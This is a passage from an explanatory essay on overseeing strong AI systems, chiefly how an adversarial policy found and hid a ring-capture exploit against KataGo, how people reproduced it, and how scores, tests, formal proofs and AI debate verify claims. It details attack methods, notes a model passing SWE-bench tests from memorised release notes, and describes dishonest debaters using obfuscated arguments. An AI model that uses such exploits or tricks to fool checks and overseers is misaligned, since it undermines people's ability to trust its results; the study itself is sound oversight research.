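- After about 220 million training steps, it was consistently luring KataGo into building one large group with few liberties. It left single stones around the group that KataGo could have captured to save itself. Some of the large groups were rings, but most were not.
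- From about 270 million steps, it mostly used rings. It still struggled against KataGo with search, because KataGo's last chance to escape came so close to the capture that a search could see the danger in time.
- Towards 500 million steps, it began to set traps that closed earlier, and started to beat KataGo with search.

Each of these strategies won games against some version of KataGo, so the adversary earned rewards that could help it progress from one to the next. A person experimenting with KataGo at full strength could not have progressed this way, because the intermediate strategies do not work against it.

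To gauge how well the adversary hid the trap, the researchers counted the moves between KataGo's last chance to save the ring and the ring's capture. The average was 6.4 moves in a sample of 25 wins against KataGo with a modest amount of search, and 8.4 in a sample of 25 wins against KataGo at 10 million visits. Training against deeper search had apparently taught the adversary to set traps that KataGo had to look further ahead to see.

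### A novice that beats a champion

The finished adversary is a poor Go player. In a month on a public Go server, it played more than 2,300 games and reached a rank of around 17 kyu, which is novice level. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 points as White. The adversary was at some disadvantage in these games because it predicted its opponents' moves as if they were KataGo. Wang and colleagues doubt that better predictions would have helped much, since the adversary's tricks often fail even against other versions of KataGo.

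The adversary does not win by calculating further ahead either. Its network is small and needs about a fiftieth of the arithmetic that KataGo's does to evaluate a position. Giving it more than 600 visits per move did not improve its results and may have made them worse.

The most encouraging part of the case for oversight is that a tester need not be better at a task than the system it tests, as long as it can predict what the system will do and tell when the system has failed. The adversary used KataGo's own network to predict its moves and the rules of Go to determine who had won, so it needed very little skill of its own.

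But the search took so many games that a person playing one an hour without a break would need about 115 years to play them all. People might need far fewer games because they can work out why a trick succeeded, but they could not search in this way. And if testing another system took a similar share of its training compute, few organisations other than its developer could afford the work.

### What the search depended on

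The adversary had four advantages that an overseer may not have:

- It had a frozen target. KataGo stayed the same however often it lost, whereas the poker program Libratus repaired its strategy overnight while professionals were probing it.
- It could query KataGo without limit, and its search did so many times for every move.
- It could start again from an empty board after each game, so a failed experiment cost nothing beyond the computing time.
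- It received its reward automatically, since a program scored each game and no person had to judge it.

Having the actual target to train against mattered, because the adversary did much worse against other programs. The researchers ran it against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo with no further training, and it still predicted their moves as if they were KataGo. It won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Both programs misjudge rings much as KataGo does, and Wu thinks an important reason for the lower win rates is that nobody had trained the adversary against them. Even these rates are remarkable for such a weak player. One of the researchers pointed out on LessWrong that someone who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-ranked player would rate among the best 250 in the world.

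People chose KataGo as the target, patched it, and supplied the training curriculum. Without the patch, nothing in training would have pushed the adversary beyond the pass attack, at least until it faced opponents with more search.

The researchers also had to check whether the adversary had exploited KataGo or their patch, because the patch had created a new flaw. Go has a kind of standoff, called seki, in which whoever plays first loses stones, so both players should leave the area alone. The patched KataGo often could not pass, so it sometimes had to make the losing move. In a separate run, the researchers trained an adversary starting from the weights of an early KataGo network instead of random weights. That adversary learned to set up these standoffs. It beat the patched KataGo but lost to the unpatched version, so it had exploited the patch rather than a weakness in KataGo itself.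 The cyclic adversary also beat unpatched KataGo, which showed that its ring attack did not depend on the patch.

### Earlier searches in poker and Go

Poker researchers had already shown that a simple attacker can expose large weaknesses in strong programs. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested programs that play two-player Texas hold'em with no limit on bets. They wanted to estimate each program's exploitability, which measures how badly a strategy does against the opponent that suits it least. For a strategy π it is

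exploitability(π) = v* − v(π, b(π))

Here v* is the result that perfect play guarantees, b(π) is the best response to π, and v(π, b(π)) is what π earns against that response. Nobody can compute b(π) for a game this large. But no opponent can do better against π than b(π), so any legal attacker's winnings against π give a lower bound on its exploitability.

The attacker that Lisý and Bowling built, called local best response, does not learn at all. It keeps a probability for every pair of cards that the program might hold. Each time the program acts, the attacker looks up how likely that action would be with each hand and updates the probabilities. It then considers its own possible bets, assuming that nobody will bet again afterwards. The expected value of a bet that adds *a* chips beyond those needed to stay in the hand is

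U(a) = f · pot + (1 − f) · [w · (pot + a) − (1 − w) · (k + a)]

where f is the probability that the program folds, w is the attacker's chance of winning if it does not, and k is the number of chips needed to match the program's last bet. The attacker chooses the action with the highest value and folds if none is above zero.

The leading programs in the 2016 poker competition had finished within 0.024 big blinds per hand of each other, a big blind being the larger of the two compulsory bets. Local best response, though crude, won several big blinds per hand from the programs it attacked. A player who immediately folded every hand would lose only 0.75 per hand, so each of these programs was more exploitable than one that always folds. Competition results had not revealed this, just as KataGo's rating had not revealed the ring weakness, because the opponents in both cases were not looking for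 the programs' particular faults.

Local best response relies on a rule of thumb about poker that does not apply to Go. Timbers and colleagues replaced the rule of thumb with a trained network and a search that draws on the opponent's own strategy, much like A-MCTS. They first tested their method, approximate best response, on two small games where they could calculate the exact answer, and it recovered between 86% and almost 100% of the possible winnings. The attack on the AlphaZero replica used this method. According to Wang and colleagues, the attacker won 90% of games when the replica used no search and 65% when it used 800 visits. Gleave suspects from one finished board that this attacker used a different flaw from the ring, but he has no complete game to confirm it. Timbers and colleagues also made their opponent search more as training went on, but they did not patch the first weakness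 they found and look for another.

One of their poker tests shows why an unsuccessful search is weak evidence that a system is safe. They set their attacker against a player that always calls, whatever its cards. The best strategy against such a player is to wait until all the cards are dealt and bet everything when the odds are favourable. The trained attacker found only 69% of the available winnings. Local best response found 99%, because its rule of thumb happened to describe this opponent exactly. A learned search can miss much of a weakness that a person would see immediately.

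Timbers and colleagues also point out that exploitability alone is a poor measure of strength. A strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is as exploitable as a program that always resigns. They suggest also measuring how much training an attacker needs to win. KataGo's passing error took much less training to exploit than its ring weakness, although the two amounts are not strictly comparable because the cyclic adversary trained against much deeper search.

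### The argument over whose win it was

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* interprets the result as showing that strong human players could beat the strongest programs. A commenter objected that this was misleading because people were carrying out a strategy found by a KataGo-style training run that used a significant fraction of KataGo's own computing budget.

The author answered with the comparison to computer preparation in chess and added that nobody denies players a win because they learned the decisive line from a friend or an opening book. The commenter replied with the case of the simulated Magnus Carlsen.

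The author replied that a player cannot memorise a whole tree of winning moves, so the machine has to provide something compact that the player can apply in many positions. If a human coach provided it, people would call it a tactic or an insight. The author accepted that copying two absurd opening moves would not count as beating Carlsen if the machine had discovered that they would give him a stroke and make him play at random. The author cared about how much the player still had to learn and apply, however strong the trainer was.

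This is a good defence of Pelrine's wins as wins at Go, since he had to apply the idea himself in each new game, but it is less convincing as a claim about discovery. A friend or an opening book passes on what people have found by playing and studying, whereas the ring attack came from a machine's training games. The adversary also produced only a trained network and a large collection of game records, and a person had to work out the strategy from those.

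## What could people do once the flaw had been shown to them?

Once the adversary had found the ring weakness, a strong amateur could use it to beat a top KataGo bot almost every time, and at least one much weaker player also won. People also used it successfully against programs that the adversary rarely beat. They had more trouble copying some of the attacks that later searches found, so the ring attack may have been unusually easy to learn.

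### Pelrine's games

Pelrine studied the adversary's game records and then played unaided. The explainer *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* rates him at about 6 dan amateur, roughly the level of an international master in chess. The table combines results from Wang and colleagues with those on *Human games*, a page on the researchers' website.

| Opponent | Conditions | Pelrine's result |
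|---|---|---|
| JBXKata005 | Even games | Won 14 of 15 |
| JBXKata005 | Head starts of 3, 5 and 9 stones | Won with each |
| KataGo | 100,000 visits | One published win |
| Leela Zero | 100,000 visits | One published win |
| Leela Zero | 4,096 visits | Won 6 of 9 |

JBXKata005 was a customised version of KataGo and the strongest bot then available on KGS, a public Go server. Nobody on the research team ran it. In the one even game Pelrine lost, he still captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win.

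Pelrine's most striking win came against a bot with a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional win virtually every game against any opponent. The bot's stones formed a ring around Pelrine's inside group from the beginning, and his own encirclement of that ring was full of holes. At move 141 the bot could easily have saved the ring or captured key stones, but it did neither, and it resigned after losing the ring. Pelrine's loose play worked because the bot did not respond to the danger.

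In the game at 100,000 visits, he played a network that Wu had recently trained for a tournament. The researchers expected this network to be at least as strong as the one the adversary had trained against. The flaw was therefore not limited to one version of KataGo.

### Wins by other people

Other players soon repeated the attack. Wang and colleagues list independent human wins against the open-source programs KataGo, ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and Sai, and against Tencent's FineArt. In April 2023 the Go teacher Nick Sibicky demonstrated the exploit on YouTube, according to the MetaFilter post *How to Beat Superhuman AIs* (2023). One of the researchers pointed to a user of the Chinese video site Bilibili who seemed to have beaten several versions of KataGo in games with a nine-stone handicap.

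The most informative case may be a mid-level club player. In the thread RobertJasiek started in February 2023, a member called gennan wrote that a 5 kyu player had reported a successful attempt two months earlier. Kyu ranks count down to 1 as players improve, and dan ranks come next, so this player was many ranks below Pelrine. The post gennan linked to is in *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo* and is probably the one reporting the win against KataGo at 50 playouts.

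KataGo plays at a professional but not superhuman level at that setting, so a 5-kyu player would normally have almost no chance against it. This one win suggests that people far weaker than Pelrine could use the idea against a professional-level program, but it does not show that they could do so reliably or against KataGo at full strength.

Exploiting the flaw still seems to require some skill. *Champion Model Is No Go*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the novice who beat the adversary could not beat KataGo by copying the adversary's strategy. The article apparently concerns the earlier pass attack, so it is weak evidence of how a novice would do with the ring attack. That attack requires a player to keep the inside group alive long enough, stop the ring from escaping and hold enough territory elsewhere. A complete beginner would struggle with all of this,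 even against an opponent that ignores the threat.

### Carrying the idea to other programs

The adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). Pelrine won six of his nine games against Leela Zero.

These results come from different settings. Leela Zero used up to 40,000 visits against the adversary but only 4,096 in Pelrine's nine games. Nine games is also a small sample, so the 95% confidence interval for his win rate is wide, from about 30% to 93%. The adversary's runs from about 3% to 12%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The difference in search probably explains only part of it, since Pelrine also won at 100,000 visits, although one published win is not enough to estimate a win rate.

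An experienced Go player offered an explanation in the LessWrong discussion of the post by Gleave and colleagues. Current neural-network programs badly misjudge the same final positions, this player wrote, but tend to play different moves on the way there. The adversary had memorised particular sequences that led KataGo into building a ring, and these often failed when another program answered differently. A person who understands that the aim is to surround a ring can drop a sequence that isn't working and try another.

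This explanation fits the results, but the two attackers also differed in other ways. The adversary was still predicting KataGo's moves, and it was a poor Go player, whereas Pelrine could use his ordinary skill to recover when a plan failed. He could also change his approach between games, while the adversary did no further training. The comparison therefore shows that a skilled person with the idea transferred it much better than this adversary did, but not how much of the advantage came from abstract understanding.

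The adversary needed about a million training games and constant access to KataGo's network. Pelrine attacked Leela Zero and a stranger's bot on a public server without either. Wang and colleagues infer that someone could learn an attack on an open-source system and then use it on one whose workings are secret. Auditors and malicious users could both do this, as long as the two systems share the flaw.

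### Why KataGo misjudges rings

Wu gave the fullest explanation of the flaw in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. It starts from KataGo's architecture, a convolutional neural network in which each layer updates every point on the board using only that point and its immediate neighbours. Information about a distant stone has to pass from neighbour to neighbour, one step per layer, which Wu compares to a game of telephone.

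Suppose the network has to work out how many liberties a large group has. Wu's guess is that it learns to pass running totals along the group's stones. A stone might receive a total of three from its eastern neighbour, add one liberty of its own and pass a total of four to the west. If e(s) is the number of empty points next to stone *s*, the message from *s* to a neighbouring stone *t* is

m(s→t) = e(s) + Σ m(u→s)

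where the sum covers every neighbour *u* of *s* in the group except *t*. A stone estimates the group's liberties by adding its own to all the messages it receives. (Wu also supposes a deduction for empty points that touch the group on several sides, which the formula leaves out.)

This works on a group that branches like a tree. Messages start at the tips of the branches, and the count of each stone's liberties reaches every other stone by exactly one route. A ring has no tips, so a message can travel all the way round and be counted again. Suppose a ring of 20 stones has three liberties left, and one of its stones touches none of them. Once messages have gone around the ring in both directions, that stone's total is six, and after a second trip it is 12. A program that relied on such a total would overestimate how much time it had to play elsewhere.

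To avoid the error, the network would have to keep track of which stones it had already counted. That takes more capacity and is harder to learn than the simpler method, which almost always works in training games because large rings are so rare. Small rings cause no trouble because they are very common in training games and a few layers can cover the whole shape.

The best evidence comes from editing positions. Wu compared a group that forms a closed ring around enemy stones with groups that surround enemy stones but leave a gap. KataGo misjudged only the closed ring, whether the ring's liberties were mostly outside it or shared with the stones inside. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo*, Wu used this comparison to reject the rival explanation that KataGo mistakes the enclosed area for an eye and overlooks the living stones inside it. If that were right, the groups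 with a gap should have caused the same error.

Wu had also trained smaller networks with fewer layers, some too shallow for information to cross the board. These networks correctly classified stones near an eye as alive, but not distant stones in the same chain. This supports the idea that information about a group travels along its stones, though it doesn't show what the network does with that information.

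Wang and colleagues compared the activity inside KataGo's network on their paired positions, with the ring closed in one and broken in the other. At layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels (separate maps of the board that the layer computes) differed strongly across the whole board. The difference disappeared when the ring was broken in both positions. The same channels had also changed in a later network trained on ring positions. This is good evidence that those channels respond to rings, but the researchers caution that the error may show most clearly at layer 26 and begin elsewhere. The comparison also doesn't show that the channels count liberties.

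Wu was more than 70% confident that the explanation was broadly right, meaning that the network's architecture and the shortage of rings in training were together the main cause. He called the specific counting method a hypothesis "without explicit evidence or confirmation". He also said he had no idea whether a transformer, a different type of network, would have less of a problem.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a transformer would avoid the flaw. In a transformer, each part of the board can draw on information from any other part within one layer, so the network doesn't need to pass totals from stone to stone. The transformer-based Go program trained for the study reached about the level of the best people at 32,768 visits. A retrained adversary still beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits, again by capturing rings. The original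 adversary, which had not been trained against it, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not the cause, and they suspect self-play training. Their result seriously weakens the part of Wu's explanation that depends on architecture, but not the rest, because the transformer also learned from its own games, where vulnerable rings were presumably rare too. A transformer could conceivably also learn to double-count, but there is less reason to expect it.

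To use the flaw, Pelrine only had to know that KataGo treats rings as safer than they are. Wu advised players to think of it as a consistent misjudgement instead of a weakness, because they could then predict what KataGo would do in new situations. For example, KataGo should also overrate the safety of an opponent's ring and fail to attack it. A player in the same thread had seen something like this when KataGo started a complicated fight or played elsewhere instead of simply killing the adversary's ring. People were unsure of the mechanism, but they understood the flaw well enough to predict errors other than the one the adversary exploited.

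### Positions that a person could judge better

The idea also helped people judge five positions that KataGo still misplayed after a billion visits of search, around 100 times what programs typically use in tournaments against each other. A Go expert on the team had picked out these positions, which meant working out when KataGo last had a chance to win each game.

The expert had the advantage of hindsight. KataGo had lost all five games, so the expert knew which group had died and could work backwards from its capture, while KataGo had to choose its moves without this information. But the expert still had to read out the fight correctly to find the last move that could have saved the group.

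Search did help in easier cases. The researchers also took ten decisive positions from games against a less developed adversary, and KataGo found a winning move in eight of them at 500,000 visits. Together, the two tests suggest that the expert's advantage was limited to one kind of position, and mainly to traps that the adversary had learned to hide from a deep search. In the rest of the game, KataGo's judgement remained far better than any person's.

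Tseng and colleagues say the attack is consistent enough that people can easily explain to beginners how to avoid it. They see this as a reason to expect that a superhuman program should be able to avoid it too.

### Later flaws were harder to copy

Pelrine's success shows that a flaw found by a machine can be simple enough for a person to remember and exploit. It doesn't show that people would have found the flaw themselves, or that the next flaw will be as easy to understand. The team's expert couldn't identify a pattern even in the first adversary's early wins.

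FAR AI later trained three more adversaries against versions of KataGo that had practised on ring positions. Pelrine tried to copy each attack by hand in 2024, always against the December 2023 version.

| Attack | Adversary's result | Pelrine's result |
|---|---|---|
| Gift attack | 91% at 512 visits | Won at 1 visit; attempts at 256 and 512 failed |
| Continuous cyclic attack | 65% at 4,096 visits | Won at 512 visits, after more than 20 attempts |
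| Big cyclic attack | 56% at 65,536 visits, against a May 2024 version | Won at 4,096 visits, after two failures |

In the gift attack, which does not use a ring, KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and then needs to capture one back. The rules forbid the recapture because it would repeat an earlier board position, so an adversary group that should have died survives. Pelrine could describe the visible parts of the attack and set them up, but KataGo did not give away the stones at 256 and 512 visits.

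FAR AI suspects that the attack also depends on balancing the values of moves across the whole board, so that KataGo rates no other move much higher than the gift but doesn't search the area deeply enough to find the danger. The balance has to be more precise as KataGo searches more, and people find it hard to learn. People could recognise the flaw and explain its consequences, but they could not bring it about against KataGo at a strength where the adversary won nine games in ten.

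The continuous cyclic attack was difficult for a different reason. Pelrine repeatedly built its distinctive shape inside the ring correctly, but KataGo responded to the danger at the end. He eventually won with a move that threatened to capture other stones and also removed one of the ring's liberties. The big cyclic attack, whose main feature is a larger ring, came later but was easier for him to learn.

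The attacks did not simply get harder to carry out with each new flaw. Pelrine could use two of the three at superhuman settings, and both were variations on an idea he already knew. The other, which he could not reproduce at those settings, exploited the only new kind of flaw. One example does not establish a pattern, but it is a reason not to assume that the ring attack was typical.

### Searching for flaws that people can recognise

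Wang and colleagues rewarded their adversary only for winning, so it was partly luck that people could follow the ring attack it found. A search can instead be designed to look for mistakes that people can recognise. Lan and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, did this for individual moves.

Researchers started with an ordinary Go position and added moves that made no real difference to it. They then looked for cases where the change led the program to choose a move so bad that even a beginner could see the mistake. Amateur players checked the examples and agreed that 90% did lead the program to an obviously inferior move. People can confirm these errors without matching the program's general strength, because the search was limited to errors they should be able to see.

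The restriction has drawbacks. Wang and colleagues point out that the attack worked on KataGo with fewer than 50 visits, which is below superhuman strength. The attack also requires the ability to insert moves for both sides, and anyone who could do that in a real game could make the opponent play terribly. The examples are better suited to testing a program than to beating it. They also don't yet provide a general idea like the ring, because an amateur can confirm each obvious mistake without learning when the next will occur.

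Research on chess comes closer to searching for ideas themselves. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut and colleagues, 2023) extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and kept only those that another AI system could learn and that seemed to be absent from human games. Four of the world's top grandmasters then studied positions that illustrated the concepts, and all four did better afterwards than before.

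These concepts were part of AlphaZero's strength, not flaws, and the four students were among the best players in the world. The study is still relevant because it checked whether ideas could be taught before asking people to spend time on them. Researchers could screen machine-found flaws similarly, for instance by checking whether a second program can reproduce the flaw from a few examples. The gift attack might still pass such a test, since a program may learn a delicate balance of move values that a person can't. The chess researchers also looked only for concepts with a simple mathematical form inside the network, so their method could miss ideas represented in a more complicated way.

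## How did a final score settle whether the flaw was real, and what replaces it in open-ended work?

In the Go case, the adversary's search used the final score as its reward about a million times, and computing it took almost no effort. The score also convinced people that the ring weakness was real, even those who could not have judged the moves. Few other tasks have such a good check. Programmers can run software, and mathematicians can have a computer check a formal proof, but these checks cover only part of the work and sometimes measure the wrong thing. For other work, people have to wait for the consequences or rely on someone's judgement.

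### What the score did in Go

Training without an automatic score is harder but still possible. If a Go expert had spent ten minutes judging each of the adversary's training games, a million games would have taken about 167,000 hours, or more than 80 years of full-time work. In June 2025, the mathematician Terence Tao described a similar obstacle to training AI systems on long proofs. "You can't hire enough humans to grade those," he said, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. A month later, OpenAI reported a gold-medal score on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, with proofs in ordinary language that three former medallists graded.

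The final score gave people far better evidence than KataGo's own estimate of its chance of winning, which typically stayed above 99% until about a move before it lost the ring. If a 99% estimate had been accurate, KataGo would have lost about ten games in every 1,000, but at 4,096 visits it lost 973.

Wang and colleagues measured this overconfidence with a standard penalty for wrong predictions, −ln(p), where p is the probability that KataGo gave to the actual result. A program that is 99% sure of winning gets a penalty of 0.01 if it wins and 4.6 if it loses. In the games the adversary won, KataGo's penalty stayed well above its self-play level until the last 40 to 50 moves, when it fell close to that level.

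The adversary's estimates changed more slowly and were less confident. Someone who compared the two programs' estimates during a game could have seen that they differed. But the adversary plays like a novice, so that person would have had little reason to trust its estimates until the capture showed which program was right.

FAR AI publishes game records, so anyone who knows the rules of Go can confirm that KataGo lost, although working out why took a Go expert. In the sample against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits, the adversary's wins were by 47.5 to 133.5 points, and it lost two games, by 155.5 and 231.5 points.

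### How much a win rate proves

As with the poker programs, an attacker's results against KataGo give a lower bound on its exploitability, which is how much more the best possible opponent would gain against it than perfect play guarantees.

Count a win as 1 and a loss as 0. With 6.5 points of compensation for White there are no draws, so perfect play always wins with one colour. A perfect player who takes each colour half the time is therefore guaranteed an average of at least 0.5 against anyone. If an adversary wins a share *w* of its games on the same terms, then

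exploitability ≥ w − 0.5

Exploitability can be at most 0.5. The cyclic adversary won 97.3% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, so KataGo's exploitability at that setting is at least 0.47, apart from a small sampling error. Later tests of the same version and settings can raise this minimum, but it holds even if a weaker adversary fails.

A low win rate proves much less than a high one. The pass adversary lost all 1,000 of its games against the patched KataGo, which is strong evidence that it would win fewer than about 0.3% of further games, but not evidence of how other opponents would do. The cyclic adversary then won all 1,048 of its games against the same patched program running without search. This raised the lower bound on the program's vulnerability from zero to the maximum.

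A search that finds no flaw is reassuring only if it would probably have found one that existed. Researchers can test this by planting a flaw and seeing whether the search finds it, as they have in some audits of language models. Even then, the result applies only to flaws like the planted one.

### The dispute over the pass attack

Even in Go, the final score did not settle every argument. The pass attack worked only because the adversary's doomed stones stayed on the board under the computer rules, a version of the simple Tromp-Taylor rules. Critics said human players would have removed those stones and given KataGo the win. When players can't agree which stones are dead, they either continue the game until the position is clear or ask a referee.

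Some critics also suggested that KataGo passed because it had learned or been configured to play as people do. Wang and colleagues reply that this sounds plausible but is wrong. KataGo has optional features for human-style play, including one that encourages it to pass when the game seems nearly over, but the researchers had switched them off. KataGo also receives the scoring rules as an input and had trained under many variants of them. The variant used in the tests was the most common one in training, although Wu estimated its share at only a few per cent, or between 10% and 20% if variants with minor differences are counted together.

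The reply establishes that KataGo made a mistake under the rules it was given, and Wu independently confirmed the vulnerability. But the reply doesn't show that the mistake matters to someone who plays by human conventions. The score settled who won under those rules, but the critics disputed whether the rules measured what they cared about.

The ring attack largely avoided this problem. The patch that stopped KataGo from passing early also meant that games usually continued until every point on the board belonged to a group or territory that was certain to survive, so there were no doubtful stones to argue about. Capturing a large ring wins points under human rules too, so critics could not dismiss the attack as a quirk of computer scoring.

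### Tests that rejected correct programs

The pass attack won on the final score, but many players would not accept the result as a win. Automatic checks of software can also fail in the opposite way, by rejecting correct work.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems that AI companies widely used to measure their models' coding ability. Each problem comes from an open-source project written in Python. The model receives the code and a description of what needs fixing, and its solution counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported.

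The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems, or 82 of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that a correct solution did not need. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name would fail.
- In 18.8%, the tests covered work that the description had not asked for. One description concerned a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also checked repairs for two others.
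- The remaining 5.1% had various other faults.

These 82 problems make up at least 16% of the benchmark, and the other 362 may include more flawed ones. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* had already warned that tests in the original benchmark were often too specific. All 82 problems still passed the review that created the Verified set, in which three experts independently examined each of 1,699 problems. One likely reason they missed so much is that a reviewer who has seen the official solution may not think of other correct ones. The later reviewers had the advantage of knowing which problems o3 repeatedly failed.

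The tests also gave credit that models may not have earned. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that it considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. For one of them, the model recalled the project's release notes, which mentioned a setting that the hidden tests required. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce parts of the original fixes or descriptions for some problems, which means the models had seen that material in training. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

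An automatic check applies a written rule consistently, but somebody still has to make sure it is the right rule. Checking the rule can take much less work than judging every result separately because people can reuse the same test for any number of solutions, though a bad test can give wrong results for all of them.

### Debate as a substitute for the score

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a way to give open-ended questions an end point that a person can check. Two AI systems each give an answer and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner. A debater needs to refute only one of its opponent's claims, so the argument can follow a single line of disagreement until it reaches a point simple enough for the judge to assess.

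Counting prime numbers shows how this could work. Suppose Alice says how many primes there are below about a million, and Bob thinks her total is wrong. Alice must then give a count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, either the two counts don't add up to it or at least one of them is wrong. Bob picks the half he disputes, and Alice divides it again. After about 20 steps they are arguing over a single number. The judge only has to check some additions and whether that number is prime.

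In the language of complexity theory, let H be a judge who can quickly decide whether a statement is true. With one answer and one reply, Alice wins a debate about question *q* if

∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1

meaning that she has an answer *x* that the judge still accepts after every possible reply *y* from Bob. Longer debates add more alternating moves. Irving and colleagues show that perfect debaters with enough turns could settle any question in a class called PSPACE, which covers everything a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the calculation takes far too long to carry out. They call this an analogy and don't expect real systems to achieve it.

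"AI Safety via Debate" uses Go as its main illustration. If a superhuman program recommends a move, only a player of about the same strength can judge it directly. But a second copy of the program can answer with a countermove, the first can answer that, and so on to the end of the game, when even a novice can count the score.

The ring weakness reveals a gap in this illustration. The score shows who won the game between the two copies, which is good evidence about the original move only if both copies played well afterwards. Two copies of KataGo would tend to misjudge the same ring, so the novice could count the score correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the move. Irving and colleagues make their claim conditional on strong play, and write that debate was not designed to solve robustness problems and would need other methods alongside it.

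Another difficulty is that an argument about an ordinary question may never reach a statement the judge can check. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) treats games like Go as debates about who wins, but concedes that few problems come in that form. Debate also depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show where this is true.

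Their experiment used images of handwritten digits. Two debating programs could see the whole image, and one had to lie about the digit. They took turns revealing single pixels to a third program that acted as judge. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels, and debate raised this to 88.9%. When the liar didn't have to commit to one false digit in advance, accuracy was only 74.4%. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but could not fake them, so the judge had reliable evidence of a kind that many verbal arguments lack.

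Experiments with written arguments have had mixed results. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports that in earlier work, debates of one or two turns about short stories had not significantly improved judges' accuracy. Its own debates did improve accuracy. They were longer, and the judges could ask questions but could not read the story. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes a harder problem from earlier experiments, called obfuscated arguments. A debater defending a false answer could build a long, complicated argument that the honest debater had no short way to refute.

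The original debate proposal assumed that an honest debater could carry out an exponential number of steps, which is impossible in practice. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) later designed rules under which a manageable number is enough, even against a dishonest debater with exponentially more computation. In theory, this makes debate more practical, but people still need to be able to judge the step where it ends.

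### Four ways to confirm a flaw

The table sorts tasks into four groups by how people can find out whether a reported flaw is real, although many tasks belong to more than one.

| Method | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Running it | Software bugs, lost games | The test may not match what people want |
| Formal proof | Mathematics, some properties of programs | The formal statement may not match the claim |
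| Waiting | Forecasts, investment advice, some medical advice | Slow, and luck affects the outcome |
| Judgement alone | Legal arguments, policy advice, the importance of a discovery | Reviewers make mistakes that nothing later exposes |

Security flaws in software are the closest common equivalent to the Go exploits. A good report includes an input that makes the program crash or reveal data it should protect, so the program's maintainers can confirm the flaw by running that input. A report without one takes far more work to check, because somebody has to read the code, decide whether the problem could occur, and perhaps build the attack.

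AI tools have made convincing reports easy to write, but maintainers, many of them volunteers in open-source projects, still have to check them. Maintainers can shift some of that work back to the people reporting by asking for a working demonstration. They still have to decide whether an attacker could trigger the problem in practice and whether the program was meant to prevent it.

A serious search can also be expensive. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, notes that Anthropic spent $100,000 running its Claude Mythos Preview model to look for weaknesses in cryptography, with instructions to look for difficult findings instead of easy ones. The organisation making the claim paid for that search, but the burden on maintainers grows when people submit the results of much cheaper searches without checking them first.

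### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

Mathematics has an even stricter check. People or AI systems can write a proof in the programming language Lean, and a computer can then verify every step. In August 2026, OpenAI published Lean proofs of ten results on problems that had been open for at least a decade, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains. By late November, about 42% of the main results had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If each family has one main result, about 216 main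 results had no formal proof.

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them and revised 14 others. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a single sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the three and a construction on which the other two depended. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit, whereas Infobae credits experts. Confirming a sign error is usually much faster when someone already knows where it is than finding it in hundreds of manuscripts.

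Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the proofs that haven't been checked in Lean. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have announced the formally verified manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Other mathematicians then wouldn't have had to sort reliable results from doubtful ones.

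AI may be able to do more of the formal checking itself. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved a famous problem about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the model took about 88 hours to develop the solution, and that formalisation and verification took another 17. If those figures were typical, checking would add about a fifth to the time. But a large share of the October release was not formalised, which suggests that checking is not always so easy.

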